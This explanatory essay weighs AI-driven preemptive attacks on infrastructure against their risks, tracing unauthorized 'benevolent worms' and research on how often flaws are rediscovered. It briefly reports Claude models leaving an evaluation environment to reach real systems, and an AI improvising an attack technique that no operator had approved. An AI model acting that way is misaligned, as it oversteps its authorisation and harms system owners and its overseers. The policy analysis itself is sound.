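# Should AI systems be used to attack infrastructure preemptively so that it can be hardened?

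## What is proposed and what the words mean

Critical infrastructure means systems such as power, water, hospitals and telecoms, whose failure would endanger health, safety or the economy. Software controls most of it, and that software contains flaws that intruders can exploit. Since 2025 researchers, AI companies and officials have proposed using AI to attack these systems before an enemy does. AI would look for weaknesses and people or AI would repair them, leaving fewer for a hostile user or a hostile AI to exploit later. AI already helps the US Energy Department find vulnerabilities in the electric grid, according to Federal News Network's *Energy Department leans on AI to harden the grid, military installations* (2026).

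The case for going ahead is that AI has made flaws easy to find, hostile users will have the same AI, and nobody can exploit a flaw that someone has already fixed.

There is strong evidence that AI has made vulnerabilities cheap to find. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not allow. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding such flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* reports that one AI system found all twelve of the catalogued vulnerabilities in a January 2026 release of OpenSSL, an encryption library that experts had audited heavily for years. The work does not require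 the most expensive models. Cybersecurity Dive describes open-source bug-finders, produced in a US government contest, that cost far less to run, and attackers can download them as easily as defenders can.

Hostile users have started using AI to attack infrastructure. When Anthropic launched Project Glasswing in April 2026 to give selected defenders early use of its model Mythos Preview, it warned that such capabilities would soon spread, perhaps to people less committed to safety. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory*, a notice to water utilities, shows that by August five US agencies were warning of attackers who used AI-generated scripts against Siemens controllers, the small industrial computers that run pumps and valves. Sabin (2026), in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack*, reported that hackers had affected the water pressure in some American towns and that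 officials had told residents to boil water as a precaution. The disruption was limited. Experts told Sabin that AI had cut the time and expertise hackers need to exploit existing weaknesses but had not fundamentally changed how they get in.

*AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, October 2026) describes tests in which the security company Frenos gave ten AI models information about an industrial target and asked each to assemble a complete attack plan. Three of the models succeeded in roughly 90% of attempts. The best foreign open-weight model, meaning one that anybody can download and run without its developer's supervision, succeeded in 36.2%. The tests did not measure whether the models could carry out their plans.

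That difference between the strongest models and the freely available ones makes the argument urgent. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* argues that defenders have two advantages for now: they can show an AI their own source code, and they can use frontier models before comparable open-weight ones exist. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) adds that refusals and filters cannot stop attackers who run the model themselves, and concludes that defenders need their own attacking agents.

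The premise about fixing first needs care, because it is true of one flaw on one machine but leaves open how many other flaws remain and how many machines still run the old version. In *AIs Discovering Vulnerabilities*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2024) imagined a future in which AI removes the findable flaws from software before it ships. New code would then be secure, he wrote, and all legacy code would be vulnerable. Utilities and hospitals run a lot of legacy code. Written testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned of the same awkward transition, with attackers using AI to find new flaws while defenders use it to harden old software.

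### Four acts and three kinds of authority

"Attack" covers at least four different acts. Despite their paper's title, Zhuo and colleagues want to confine attacking agents to audited cyber ranges, which are closed networks built for practice. Someone could accept their whole argument and still object to an AI interacting with a working water plant.

Studying a copy means reading a program's code, or running the program on equipment that nobody depends on. The copy can be as elaborate as a simulated water treatment plant. Anthropic's *Experimenting with AI to defend critical infrastructure* reports that researchers at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, had the company's model Claude rehearse attacks on one, and estimated that the job took three hours instead of several weeks. During one run, a tool that the researchers had supplied failed, and Claude switched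 to another known technique for getting past the same Windows security feature. Improvising like this is useful in a simulation, but in a live plant it would mean taking a step that no operator had approved.

Probing a live system from outside means sending it traffic and watching how it responds, without entering it. This is routine on an office network. It is riskier with operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and breakers, because unexpected traffic can make them malfunction. Sabin notes that even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt essential operations.

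Breaking in means getting past a system's controls with an exploit, which is a working way to use a vulnerability. Changing the system means altering what runs on it, for example by installing a patch (a change to software that removes a vulnerability), deleting a malicious program, or switching a device off. Breaking in alone doesn't remove the vulnerability, so anyone who wants to harden a machine without its owner's help usually has to both break in and change it.

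Each act can rest on the owner's agreement, on a court order or statute, or on nobody's permission at all.

| Act | The owner agreed | A court or statute allowed it | Nobody allowed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a copy | An open-source project signs up for AI scans of its code | A copyright exemption lets a researcher take apart the software in a device she bought | A tester dissects a vendor's program against the licence terms |
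| Probing from outside | A utility hires a firm to scan its network | A national agency scans the country's internet addresses under a statute | A stranger scans water plants to see which ones respond |
| Breaking in | A hospital pays a team to get past its defences | Police enter a hijacked router under a warrant | An AI agent gets out of its test environment and into a company's servers |
| Changing the system | A utility's technician installs a patch | Police delete malicious software from private computers under a court order | A self-spreading program repairs the machines it enters |

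A benevolent worm is a self-spreading program that someone releases with the stated aim of repairing the machines it enters. Unauthorized patching is the wider term for any change that makes someone else's system safer without the owner's consent.

Permission for one act does not stop an AI from going on to another. Anthropic's *Security* news page lists an account from July 2026 of three cases in which a Claude model reached the internet from an evaluation environment and accessed real systems. Anthropic had set up a test, but the owners of the real systems had not given permission.

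It can also be unclear whose permission is needed. A utility owns its pumps and computers, a vendor owns the control program, and the program may contain open-source code that anyone can study without consent. AI companies that now offer scanning services ask for consent anyway, because a report makes work for the maintainer (the person or group responsible for the software), who is often unpaid in open-source projects. In OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, for instance, researchers check each flaw, help with the patch and disclose the flaw through the project's own channels.

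A safe harbour is a promise or legal rule that protects good-faith security researchers from prosecution or lawsuits. It can partly substitute for an owner's consent to testing. Thacker's *Operation Floodlight* proposes combining a safe harbour with government payments for finding serious flaws in infrastructure whose owners never invited testing. It would still forbid any test that could disrupt operational technology.

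### One flaw, from discovery to deployment

Suppose a town's water utility runs a control-room program that shows the level in each tank and starts and stops the pumps. A vendor supplied the program, which uses an open-source library to handle messages between the control room and the pump stations. Two volunteers maintain the library. Under one rare condition, it accepts a command without checking who sent it. The town is fictional, but each of the delays described below has a real counterpart.

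The first step is discovery, in which an AI system reads the library and flags the faulty line. CSET's *AI and the Software Vulnerability Lifecycle* explains that language models suit this work because most new vulnerabilities are variants of known patterns. Flaws that appear only when a program interacts with other systems are much harder to catch. The flaw is called a zero-day until the software's maker issues a fix.

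It is still only a candidate, and someone has to validate it, typically by reproducing the fault in an isolated copy. Many candidates are never confirmed. In a sweep of its own systems, OpenAI identified 37% of findings as duplicates and reproduced 19.5% by running the software. A failure to reproduce does not prove a finding false, because sometimes the test environment was the problem. After that filter the false-positive rate was 0.81%, so validation is worth doing, but it requires someone to build the test environments, and a pump station is harder to copy than a web service.

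The next step is to report the flaw. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer privately and publishes details only after an agreed time or a fix. Anthropic plans a 30-day period for its more serious findings from January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). A good report can get a quick response. Agarwal's *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery* follows two disclosures from 2026, one in medical-imaging software and one in a library for electrical substations. The AI-assisted reports gave the exact file and line, and the maintainers confirmed the flaws and began committing fixes within a day. But bad reports slow the handling of all reports. In January 2026, the maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, closed their bug bounty, which paid outsiders for valid vulnerability reports, after a flood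 of worthless AI-written reports had pushed the share of confirmed ones from above 15% to below 5%.

Our two volunteers now write the patch. Their patch may look right but be wrong. CSET warns against "patching the exploit", which means blocking one route to the flaw while leaving its root cause in place. Once they publish a correct patch, anyone can read it and work out what it repairs. Agarwal cites the software company Ivanti, which shipped a routine-looking release in February 2025. Investigators assessed that a China-linked group had probably studied the patch, and the group was breaking into unpatched machines by mid-March, weeks before the public warning. Publishing the library's fix has therefore made the town temporarily less safe. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) reports that defenders may now have hours to respond after a flaw becomes public, and that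 there was a record of more than 600 Microsoft fixes in one month.

The last and slowest stage is deployment, which means installing the patch on the machines that need it. The volunteers must publish a numbered release, the vendor must build it into the control program and check that the result is safe, and the utility must find a time when the pumps can run without their computer. The utility may also have to send somebody to each station. In the substation case, 76 days passed between the first public fixes and a release that contained them. In the imaging case, seven weeks passed before any warning, and there was still no numbered release. Neither advisory reported attacks in the interval. IFP's *Operation Patchlight* (2025), a plan for federal money to find and fix such flaws with AI, reports that hospitals take an average of 491 days to apply critical security updates to their equipment.

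AI can take over several of these stages at once. A cyber-reasoning system finds, proves and patches vulnerabilities without human help. A patching agent writes and tests patches, and sometimes installs them. OpenAI had its Codex agents write every patch in its sweep. The pump station would still need a maintenance window to install a patch. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, reported the announcement in which Anthropic conceded that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

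### Four tests

Any attempt to harden systems by attacking them first, with AI or without, has to answer four questions.

1. Does it find what attackers would find? A thousand repaired flaws buy little safety if intruders would have used others. The best evidence is rediscovery, the finding of the same vulnerability by a second party independently, and it is hard to read. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 442 catalogued vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, of which attackers had used two. That could mean that the fixes came in time, or that attackers never cared. Duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger rose from two to more than 1,600 between September and November, which suggests plenty of rediscovery. But Anthropic updates the ledger in bulk, and a duplicate is more likely the work of another defender than of a thief.

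2. Does the fix reach the machines? The number to ask for is machines patched, and what programmes publish is usually flaws found or patches written (Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 open-source flaws by late November 2026, per EconoTimes). Even OpenAI, which controls both its code and its servers, discovered on checking that patches its engineers had accepted were not yet running everywhere.

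3. What does the intervention break? OpenAI had to roll back 0.53% of its fixes, about one in 190. For a company that can restore the previous version remotely, that is a very good rate. It would be a less comfortable one for pumps, or for a scanner with a patient in it, and it comes from systems whose engineers knew them and had tested each patch on a running copy.

4. Who answers for it? If the patch stops the town's pumps, the volunteers, the vendor, the utility and the AI company can each point at another. A contract or a court order at least names someone; a benevolent worm leaves the town with an anonymous author and a dry main. Responsibility for doing nothing is just as easy to lose. Inside OpenAI, a single company, teams accepted 90.6% of the flaws that its agents routed to them, and the chain from a volunteer's library to a pump station crosses several organisations. Agarwal would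 give every case a named owner and a decision date, on the grounds that "waiting on vendor" is "a status, not a decision".

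## Worms written to do good, 1982 to 2008

The idea of sending one self-spreading program to clean up after another is almost as old as computer networks. In the early 1970s, engineers on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, wrote a program called Creeper that moved from one computer to the next, and then a version that also copied itself. A later program, Reaper, travelled the same network looking for copies of Creeper and logging them out. Shoch and Hupp (1982) recount this history in *The "Worm" Programs*, which describes their own experiments at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center. They called their programs worms, after the "tapeworm" in a John Brunner novel.

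Shoch and Hupp's worms ran with permission. The center had over 100 Alto computers on one network, and many of them sat idle at night, running a memory test. A worm queried one machine after another. If a machine replied that it was idle, the worm requested a restart, and the machine loaded the worm's program. Nothing on the network could take over a busy Alto. Shoch and Hupp also left out the software for writing to disks, so a worm could not alter a disk that a colleague had left in a drive. Anybody could take a machine back by restarting it. One worm displayed a cartoon of the day on screens around the building. Another loaded a test program onto as many as 120 machines, which then exchanged data in pairs to show which network connections were faulty.

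Even so, a small worm that Shoch and Hupp left running one night went wrong, and in the morning they found dozens of crashed machines. They suspected that one copy of the program had become corrupted on its way between computers. Each machine that loaded the bad copy crashed, and the worm then searched for another machine to replace it. Some of the computers that might still have been running the worm were in locked rooms. Shoch and Hupp had worried about something like this and had built in an emergency stop, a network message that made every copy quit. It worked, but 100 machines around the building were left dead.

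They then added more error checks and a "worm watcher", a program that could shrink or shut down any worm that outgrew its limits. After that the worms ran flawlessly, one of them for over a month. Shoch and Hupp had shown that good worms can work on a uniform network, with willing users and a tested way to stop them. The internet offers neither the uniform network nor the willing users. In a 2005 comment on Schneier's blog post *Benevolent Worms*, the security researcher Nicholas Weaver wrongly said that Shoch and Hupp had concluded that "good worms don't work".

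### Repairs without permission

In 1998 much of the internet still had a known security hole in BIND, a program that looks up internet addresses. A hacker group published a worm that could spread through the hole. Max Butler, a Californian consultant who tested companies' defences, released his own variant, which broke into each machine and then closed the hole. It spread through hundreds of military and defence-contractor computers in a few days, according to *Eighteen months for 'White Hat' Hacker* (Poulsen, 2001). Butler told the court that he had felt he was "in a race" to close the holes before people with worse intentions used them. He did not tell the court why he had kept some of the original worm's malicious features. One of these installed a back door on every machine, a hidden way in for anyone who knew about it.

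Monitoring at Berkeley Lab, one of the targets, helped investigators trace Butler. Berkeley Lab (2000) reports that the intruder attacked 13 University of California computers and then used a US Air Force machine to attack nine of the laboratory's own. Staff took the nine offline and the laboratory suffered no significant harm, but the intruder went on to use the university's computers against other sites. He also sent one of the laboratory's researchers an anonymous e-mail saying that he only wanted to demonstrate how vulnerable the internet was.

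Butler pleaded guilty to one felony, unauthorized access that recklessly caused damage, according to Reuters' *Ex-FBI Computer Informant Pleads Guilty to Hacking* (2000). A judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison and ordered him to pay $60,000 in restitution, rejecting his lawyer's argument that the Air Force and other victims had miscalculated their losses. *Hacker Max Ray Butler Pleads Guilty* (Prince, 2009) reports that he later pleaded guilty to wire fraud in a case about stolen credit card data. The later plea is weak evidence of what he intended in 1998, but it illustrates why owners might want to know who controls a back door into their systems.

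Programmers wrote at least three more repair worms in 2001. *Up With Good Worms* (Rapoza, 2003) describes Cheese, which entered Linux systems that had a known hole and patched them. The other two responded to Code Red, a malicious worm that infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours, according to *Code-Red* by Moore, Shannon and Brown. On 1 September, somebody calling himself Herbert HexXer posted the source code of Code Green, which would repair machines that still had Code Red. LinuxSecurity's *Automatic patching* quotes his disclaimer that he would take no responsibility for damage and that people should understand the code before playing with it. Another programmer posted a similar program, CRclean, after deliberately breaking it.

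Code Green may never have touched a stranger's computer. Weaver and Ellis (2006), in *White worms don't work*, list it as a worm that somebody wrote, separately from the ones that somebody released. ("White worm" is their term for a benevolent worm. They avoid "good" because a machine's owner may not think it is.)

### Welchia

In August 2003 a worm called Blaster spread through a flaw in Windows, slowing the internet and making computers restart. On 15 August a subscriber to a security mailing list suggested writing a new worm that would remove Blaster, install Microsoft's patch and move on to the next machine. Schmehl (2003), a university security officer, answered that this would mean explaining to users that some worms are bad and others are good. Three days later, someone released a worm based on the same idea.

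Welchia, also known as Nachi, infected computers through the same flaw as Blaster or through a second one. It deleted Blaster if it was present, tried to download Microsoft's patch, restarted the computer so that the patch would take effect, and searched for more machines to infect. IT World Canada reported that Symantec, an antivirus company, had warned that this search was aggressive enough to slow whole networks.

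The best-documented victim is the Navy/Marine Corps Intranet, which the contractor EDS ran for the US Navy. Welchia got in on the afternoon of Monday 18 August. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that it nearly halted web services on 50,000 PCs, on a network with just under 97,000 users. EDS admitted only to "intermittent delays" in e-mail and access to some shared drives, and pointed out that individual desktops still worked, but Weaver (2003) passed on a report that three-quarters of the network had been unusable. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) reports that about 5,000 computers still had trouble on Thursday, and that repair crews were travelling to small, remote sites that they could not fix over the network. By Friday about 95% of the network was working.

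Other victims included:

- **Air Canada**, which had to check in passengers by hand at airports across the country, according to the Associated Press' *Computer virus hinders Air Canada operations*. The worm did not reach the systems that handled flight operations, an airline spokeswoman said in The Irish Times' *Virus cripples Air Canada check-in counters*.
- **The state of Kentucky**, where it slowed hundreds and possibly thousands of government computers. CBS News' *New Worms On Cyber-Prowl* lists Medicaid, food stamps and child support among the services affected.
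- **Two financial institutions**, whose Diebold cash machines caught the worm. Poulsen (2003), in *Nachi worm infected Diebold ATMs*, calls this the first confirmed case of malicious code on cash machines. Diebold had not installed Microsoft's patch on them, although it had been out for over a month. A technician has to visit many such machines to patch them.
- **The US State Department**, which lost its system for screening visa applicants for a few hours in September, as Naraine (2003), in *Welchia Hits State Department Computers*, reported.

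It isn't clear that Welchia was benevolent. Weaver and Ellis say that it opened a back door on the machines it infected, and that its patching was meant to prevent double infection and remove a competitor that made those machines unstable. CBS News and IT World Canada described the worm in some detail at the time without mentioning a back door, and a Kentucky official told CBS News that it did nothing very harmful to the PC itself. The patching doesn't settle the matter. As Weaver and Ellis point out, attackers routinely close the hole they came in through because they don't want to share the computers they hijack, so an owner who discovers that a stranger has patched her machine still has to find out what else the stranger did to it.

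There is less doubt that Welchia's traffic disrupted networks. Weaver and Ellis conclude that it did so far more than Blaster, the worm it was displacing. They blame Welchia's faulty scanner, which flooded local networks, whereas Blaster had searched for new victims slowly. Blaster did real harm too, interfering that week with some of Ontario's emergency computers while officials dealt with the aftermath of a huge blackout. Nobody seems to have counted the machines that Welchia repaired, so it is hard to weigh its benefits against the disruption.

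### Why a late counter-worm loses

Welchia came about a week after Blaster and was badly written. A quicker, better-written worm might have done more good than harm. Weaver and Ellis used a simulation to test whether being quicker would have helped.

The scenario assumes 300,000 vulnerable machines scattered among the internet's roughly 4.3 billion possible addresses. A malicious worm starts to spread, and each infected machine tries 200 addresses a second. Once the worm has infected a given share of the vulnerable machines, a counter-worm starts from a single machine and spreads at the same speed. Each worm makes the machines it reaches immune to the other.

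Apart from a simultaneous release, the earliest counter-worm release tested was when 0.01% of machines were infected. It saved a median of less than 3% of the machines over 100 runs. Later releases had a negligible effect.

This seems surprising, because 0.01% of 300,000 is only 30 machines. But a worm grows by doubling. Starting from one machine, it reaches 2, 4, 8, 16 and then 32, so 30 machines is just short of five doublings (2 to the power of 4.9 is about 30). That is the "nearly 5-generation head start" in the paper. The counter-worm doubles equally fast, so it never closes the gap. When it has 2 machines the malicious worm has about 60, and when it has 100 the malicious worm has about 3,000. The ratio stays near 30 to 1 until no vulnerable machines remain, which leaves the counter-worm with about one machine in 31, or 3.2%. The same arithmetic roughly reproduces the other results:

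| Machines infected when the counter-worm starts | Malicious worm's lead, in doublings | Share saved, by simple ratio | What Weaver and Ellis report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (simultaneous release) | 0 | 50% | 50% expected |
| 30 (0.01%) | 4.9 | 3.2% | Under 3% in the median run |
| 300 (0.1%) | 8.2 | 0.3% | Negligible |
| 3,000 (1%) | 11.6 | 0.03% | Negligible |
| 30,000 (10%) | 14.9 | 0.003% | Negligible |

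The worm also needs only minutes to build this lead. With these settings, about one address in 14,300 belongs to a vulnerable machine, so an infected machine finds a new victim roughly every 72 seconds. The worm therefore doubles about every 50 seconds and reaches 30 machines in around four minutes. A defender who noticed the worm, wrote a counter-worm, tested it and released it within four minutes would still lose 97% of the machines.

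The result depends on the two worms spreading equally fast. Weaver and Ellis defend this assumption by saying that an attacker can copy any trick that speeds up the counter-worm. A competent attacker could, but Blaster was slow, and a well-made counter-worm could have outpaced it. Weaver (2003) addressed that case on the mailing list Bugtraq, pointing out that even a slow worm can close the vulnerability it used, sometimes by accident. The Slammer worm, for example, froze the program it had entered, so nothing else could get in the same way. A counter-worm would then need a different vulnerability.

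Releasing a ready-made worm automatically might save time, but it requires automatic detection. Weaver and Ellis thought that a single false alarm could be catastrophic if it set off the worm, and the best detectors they cite gave slightly more than one false alarm a day.

### A worm released before any attack

None of this counts against a worm released before an attack begins. With the same settings, a lone counter-worm would reach half of the 300,000 machines in about 15 minutes and then most of the rest. Weaver dismissed this case in 2003, arguing that automatic updates could do the same job. But automatic updates only help owners who turn them on, and people who wanted good worms were worried about the owners who didn't.

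Rapoza made the case for worms written to do good in April 2003, four months before Welchia. He opposed vigilante worms like Cheese and wanted the programme run by a trusted body such as CERT, which coordinates responses to computer emergencies, or SANS, a security training institute. He argued that most attacks used holes for which a patch had existed for months or years, so there was time to write a worm carefully and have experts review it. The worm could carry an expiry date and limit its own traffic. On consent, he thought that an owner who had ignored a patch for that long had given up responsibility for a machine that now threatened others. He compared such an owner to someone who spreads SARS in crowded theatres and objects to quarantine.

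Weaver and Ellis object that a worm designed to avoid congestion would spread much more slowly than a malicious one, but this hardly matters unless the two are racing. Their other objections apply even without a race, and Welchia had already illustrated several of them.

The Navy is a counterexample to the claim, made by a commenter called Ryan on Schneier's blog in 2008, that a good worm only enters machines that a bad one would have entered anyway. The Navy's antivirus software had kept Blaster out. The Navy had not abdicated responsibility either. It had spent a month testing Microsoft's patch, because earlier patches had caused trouble, and was preparing to install it that week. A worm cannot easily detect whether an owner is testing a patch or has forgotten about it.

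Control is a harder problem. If a worm can reach half its targets in 15 minutes, its author has about that long to notice a mistake. Weaver and Ellis discuss one serious attempt to solve this, Dave Aitel's "nematodes", named after worms that some gardeners release to kill pests. Aitel proposed that a nematode should enter a machine only if it found a token of permission there, a central server authorized it, or a map of allowed routes included the step. The map could, for example, allow a nematode inside a certain block of addresses to spread to the rest of the block. But many organisations use the same private addresses internally. If someone took an infected laptop to another organisation, the nematode could spread there while still following its map. An error in the map would also travel with the nematode to every machine it infects, whereas an error in an ordinary vulnerability scanner's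 list only makes it probe the wrong machines once.

A worm can also do damage by working as intended. Many patches require a restart, and Weaver and Ellis argue that restarting a critical machine that is infected but running steadily may do more harm than leaving the infection alone. Rapoza accepted that a good worm might break some systems, and thought this was justified when the alternative was an army of hijacked computers. That is reasonable if the broken system is one badly run office server, but Welchia's victims included an airline's check-in desks, and its author had no way of knowing that in advance. Welchia was set to expire at the start of 2004, too late to prevent the disruption it caused in August 2003.

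Schneier (2003) put consent first. He approved of patching other people's machines without annoying them, but not without their consent. His engineering argument is more persuasive. Good software distribution lets people choose their options, adapts to each machine, is easy to stop or undo, and leaves a clear record of what was installed where. A successful worm is small, quiet and hard to stop, and each change that makes it a better worm makes it worse at delivering software. He added that administrators regularly break hundreds of their own machines with a bad update, but they can at least stop the update when they notice.

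The owner may also know something that the repairer doesn't. In a comment on Schneier's 2008 post, a programmer called Bob said he kept an old iMac on an outdated operating system because he was rebuilding a program that ran on it, and an uninvited update would have ruined his work. Another commenter, Dave C., answered the general argument about consent by saying that nobody has a right to start a fire on their own property and keep the fire department away. But fire departments and quarantine officers are accountable to someone. Rapoza saw the problem of accountability, and left open who would run the good worms, which flaws they would fix and how owners would find out.

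Weaver and Ellis note that releasing a worm onto other people's machines was a felony in the United States, whatever the motive, and that a worm approved by one government could still break the law in other countries it reached. They thought a country it damaged might even treat it as an act of war. In *Good Worms Are a Bad Idea*, Seltzer (2008) describes researchers at the security company TippingPoint who had taken control of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. They could have shut down the malicious programs on it but chose not to because of liability. Seltzer thought only a government should act without the owner's consent, and didn't trust an international body to do it.

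### The same job by consent

Weaver and Ellis's alternative is patch management. The owner installs a small program on each machine that accepts patches from an administrator, and the network can block any machine that lacks it. Patches then reach every enrolled machine and no others. This can also be faster than any worm, because the administrator doesn't have to search for the machines. In his 2005 comments, Weaver bet that he could send a description of a new worm to subscribers' defences in under ten seconds. The worm in his later simulation took about 50 seconds to double.

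The argument also defeats the case for the more careful good worms, because a machine that could hold one of Aitel's permission tokens could run a patch-management program instead, with much less risk.

Critics sometimes confused spreading from machine to machine with breaking in. In 2008 New Scientist reported that Milan Vojnovic and colleagues at Microsoft Research wanted software updates to spread between computers as worms do, without relying on central servers. Wilson said in the trade publication Dark Reading that this could happen without users' involvement or even knowledge. Schneier called it "a stupid idea" in another post titled *Benevolent Worms* and reprinted his 2003 objections. Several commenters who had looked at the study told him he had misread it. They said it was about how efficiently information spreads through a network and mentioned worms as one application among many.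 Schneier added a note that Microsoft was trying to dispel the rumour.

The commenters had the stronger argument. Schneier's objections apply to programs that enter machines without consent, not to an update that passes between computers whose owners have agreed to it. His statement that viral propagation is "inherently bad" is too broad, and would also rule out the worms at Xerox.

Weaver and Ellis recommend patch management for networks that somebody controls, but it cannot reliably recover a machine that an intruder has already taken over. Patches also still need testing, and the Navy's delay came from checking the patch. Captain Chris Christopher, who helped direct the Navy network, said afterwards that it would have been nice to push the patch out two days earlier.

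For home users who could not look after their own computers, Schneier recommended automatic updates. He expected updates to break some systems and criminals to eventually hijack the update channel, but thought this was much better than never patching. His recommendation does not help machines that have no administrator and no automatic updates, including many of the home devices that strangers later tried to repair with self-spreading programs. Seltzer had predicted in 2008 that somebody would eventually make a serious attempt at such a repair in secret, and that innocent people would suffer for it.

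## Does finding flaws first make anyone safer? Research and bug bounties since 2004

The two sides in the debate over benevolent worms disagreed about consent and control, but both assumed that finding flaws and publishing patches makes computers safer. The security engineer Eric Rescorla questioned that assumption in his 2004 paper *Is finding security holes a good idea?*

If a program contains a very large number of flaws and searchers find them more or less at random, a criminal would probably never have found the flaw that a friendly researcher finds today. Fixing it would then take almost nothing away from attackers, but publishing the fix tells all of them about the flaw while many machines are still unpatched, often for months. If this is right, using AI to find thousands of flaws could do more harm than good.

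### Rescorla's condition

Rescorla compared two ways a flaw can be discovered. In one, a friendly researcher finds it and tells the vendor, who publishes a warning and a patch together. Nobody has exploited the flaw before then, but afterwards attackers read the warning and break into machines whose owners have not installed the patch. In the other, a criminal finds the flaw and uses it secretly with a few associates. Eventually a victim notices, the vendor publishes a patch, and the same public attacks follow.

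Now imagine a researcher who has just found a flaw and believes she is the first. Let P be the cost of the public attacks, S the cost of the secret ones, and p the probability that a criminal will find the same flaw if she says nothing. If she reports it, the cost is P. If she keeps quiet, the cost is zero when no criminal finds it and S + P when one does. Reporting therefore lowers the expected cost of intrusions only if

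p × (S + P) > P

If secret attacks do as much damage as public ones, disclosing a flaw reduces the total damage only if p, the chance that someone else would rediscover it, is above 50%. Rescorla thought that secret attacks usually do less damage, because few people know about the flaw and the attacks don't stay secret for long. He cited an estimate that they become public after about a month.

He could not observe p directly, so he looked for signs that searchers were using up the supply of flaws. If they were, reports about a given program should become rarer as it ages. He used a public database from May 2003 to track reports for four operating systems: Windows NT 4.0, Solaris 2.5.1, FreeBSD 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. None showed a reliable decline. When he grouped flaws by the year in which programmers had introduced them, only reports of flaws from 1999 clearly declined. Pooling all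 1,391 flaws produced a decline with a half-life of about two and a half years, but he warned that pooling exaggerates the decline.

If there is no decline, the supply is practically endless, p is close to zero and reporting always does harm. If the decline is slow, someone will eventually find every flaw, and reporting only brings the public attacks forward. People generally prefer a cost later to the same cost now. Rescorla calculated that if they discount future costs by 3% a year, reporting is worthwhile only when secret attacks would add more than about 12% to the cost of the public ones. With a 12% discount rate, the threshold is 52%. He thought secret attacks were unlikely to add even 10%.

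That judgment is the weakest part of the argument. An intruder who spends a year unnoticed inside a power company could plausibly do more than 12% extra damage. A correspondent on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, objected that some of the most damaging flaws had stayed secret for months. Rescorla saw no contradiction. He hypothesized that criminals and friendly researchers find "basically disjoint" sets of bugs, so criminals could have secret, damaging bugs that researchers would not have found.

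Rescorla's argument covers the routine publication of new examples of familiar kinds of flaw, and he did not claim to have proved that finding flaws is useless. He thought that research on new kinds of flaw, or on automatic discovery, might well be worthwhile. He also noted that the calculation changes if a vendor can fix a flaw without revealing it, for example by including the fix in a regular update. But attackers were already rumoured to take patches apart to see what they repaired. He mainly advised shifting some effort from finding flaws to installing patches faster, which reduces P.

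### How often two people find the same flaw

In a mailing-list discussion of the paper, Thor Lancelot Simon replied that "a lot of experience" had taught him that others were likely to find the bugs he found. Rescorla conceded that the question was open and that nobody had studied it enough.

A year later, Ozment made the first attempt to measure rediscovery, in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*. He searched Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 for flaws credited to more than one finder, then checked that the finders had worked independently by reading their reports or writing to them. Of the 182 flaws with a credited finder, 14 (7.7%) had at least two independent finders. This is probably an undercount, since Microsoft may not have credited everyone and people rarely report a flaw after the patch is out.

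Ozment correctly concluded that he had disproved Rescorla's assumption that rediscovery is rare enough to neglect. But a rediscovery rate of 7.7% satisfies Rescorla's condition only if secret attacks do at least 12 times as much damage as public ones.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used a much larger sample of 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, in four pieces of software. They counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it. The overall rate was 12.7%, but it was 21.9% for the Android phone system, 14% for the Firefox browser, 10.8% for Chrome and 3.5% for OpenSSL. The OpenSSL figure is based on only two duplicates and on poor records. It omits Heartbleed, a flaw that had been in the code for years before two teams found it within days of each other in 2014, because OpenSSL's records name only one of them.

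These are revised figures. When the study first appeared in July 2017, CyberScoop reported its rate as 15 to 20% a year. Herr and colleagues then found that many "duplicates" in Chrome's database came from one person reporting the same flaw twice or from Google's automatic testing system finding it again. They checked the duplicates by hand and published lower rates in October.

The lowest estimates come from RAND, an American research institute that got access to a private collection of exploits. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* describes 207 exploits that a research group built between 2002 and 2016. RAND code-named the group BUSBY and treated it as a stand-in for a national government. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* adds that the group's members were active in the "gray and white markets" for exploits. RAND divided the 14 years into intervals and checked at the end of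 each one what share of the flaws BUSBY held had become public through someone else's work. The median was 0.87% for 90-day intervals and 5.7% for one-year intervals. When RAND treated the whole 14 years as one interval, the share was 40%.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from the choice of flaws. Herr and colleagues studied flaws reported to vendors, including some that would be hard to exploit. BUSBY kept flaws that were useful for breaking in, and a group like that has good reason to prefer ones that nobody else is likely to find. Flashpoint, a security company, quotes RAND's suggestion that people in the private exploit business may look for different flaws from those who intend to share what they find. That suggestion is close to Rescorla's idea of disjoint sets.

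RAND's method also removes easily found flaws from the count. At the end of each interval, RAND discarded the flaws that had become public, so its collection was increasingly made up of flaws that were harder to find. In Herr and colleagues' data, by contrast, more than 60% of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report. Few could have come much later, because the counting stops when the vendor publishes a patch. A vendor that takes longer to patch flaws will therefore seem to have more rediscoveries.

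The data also have problems. RAND had accurate dates for only 61% of its flaws, and Flashpoint complained that RAND probably did not know when the second finder discovered a flaw, only when it became public. Herr and colleagues had better records, but only for open-source software, while about 60% of BUSBY's flaws were in closed-source products.

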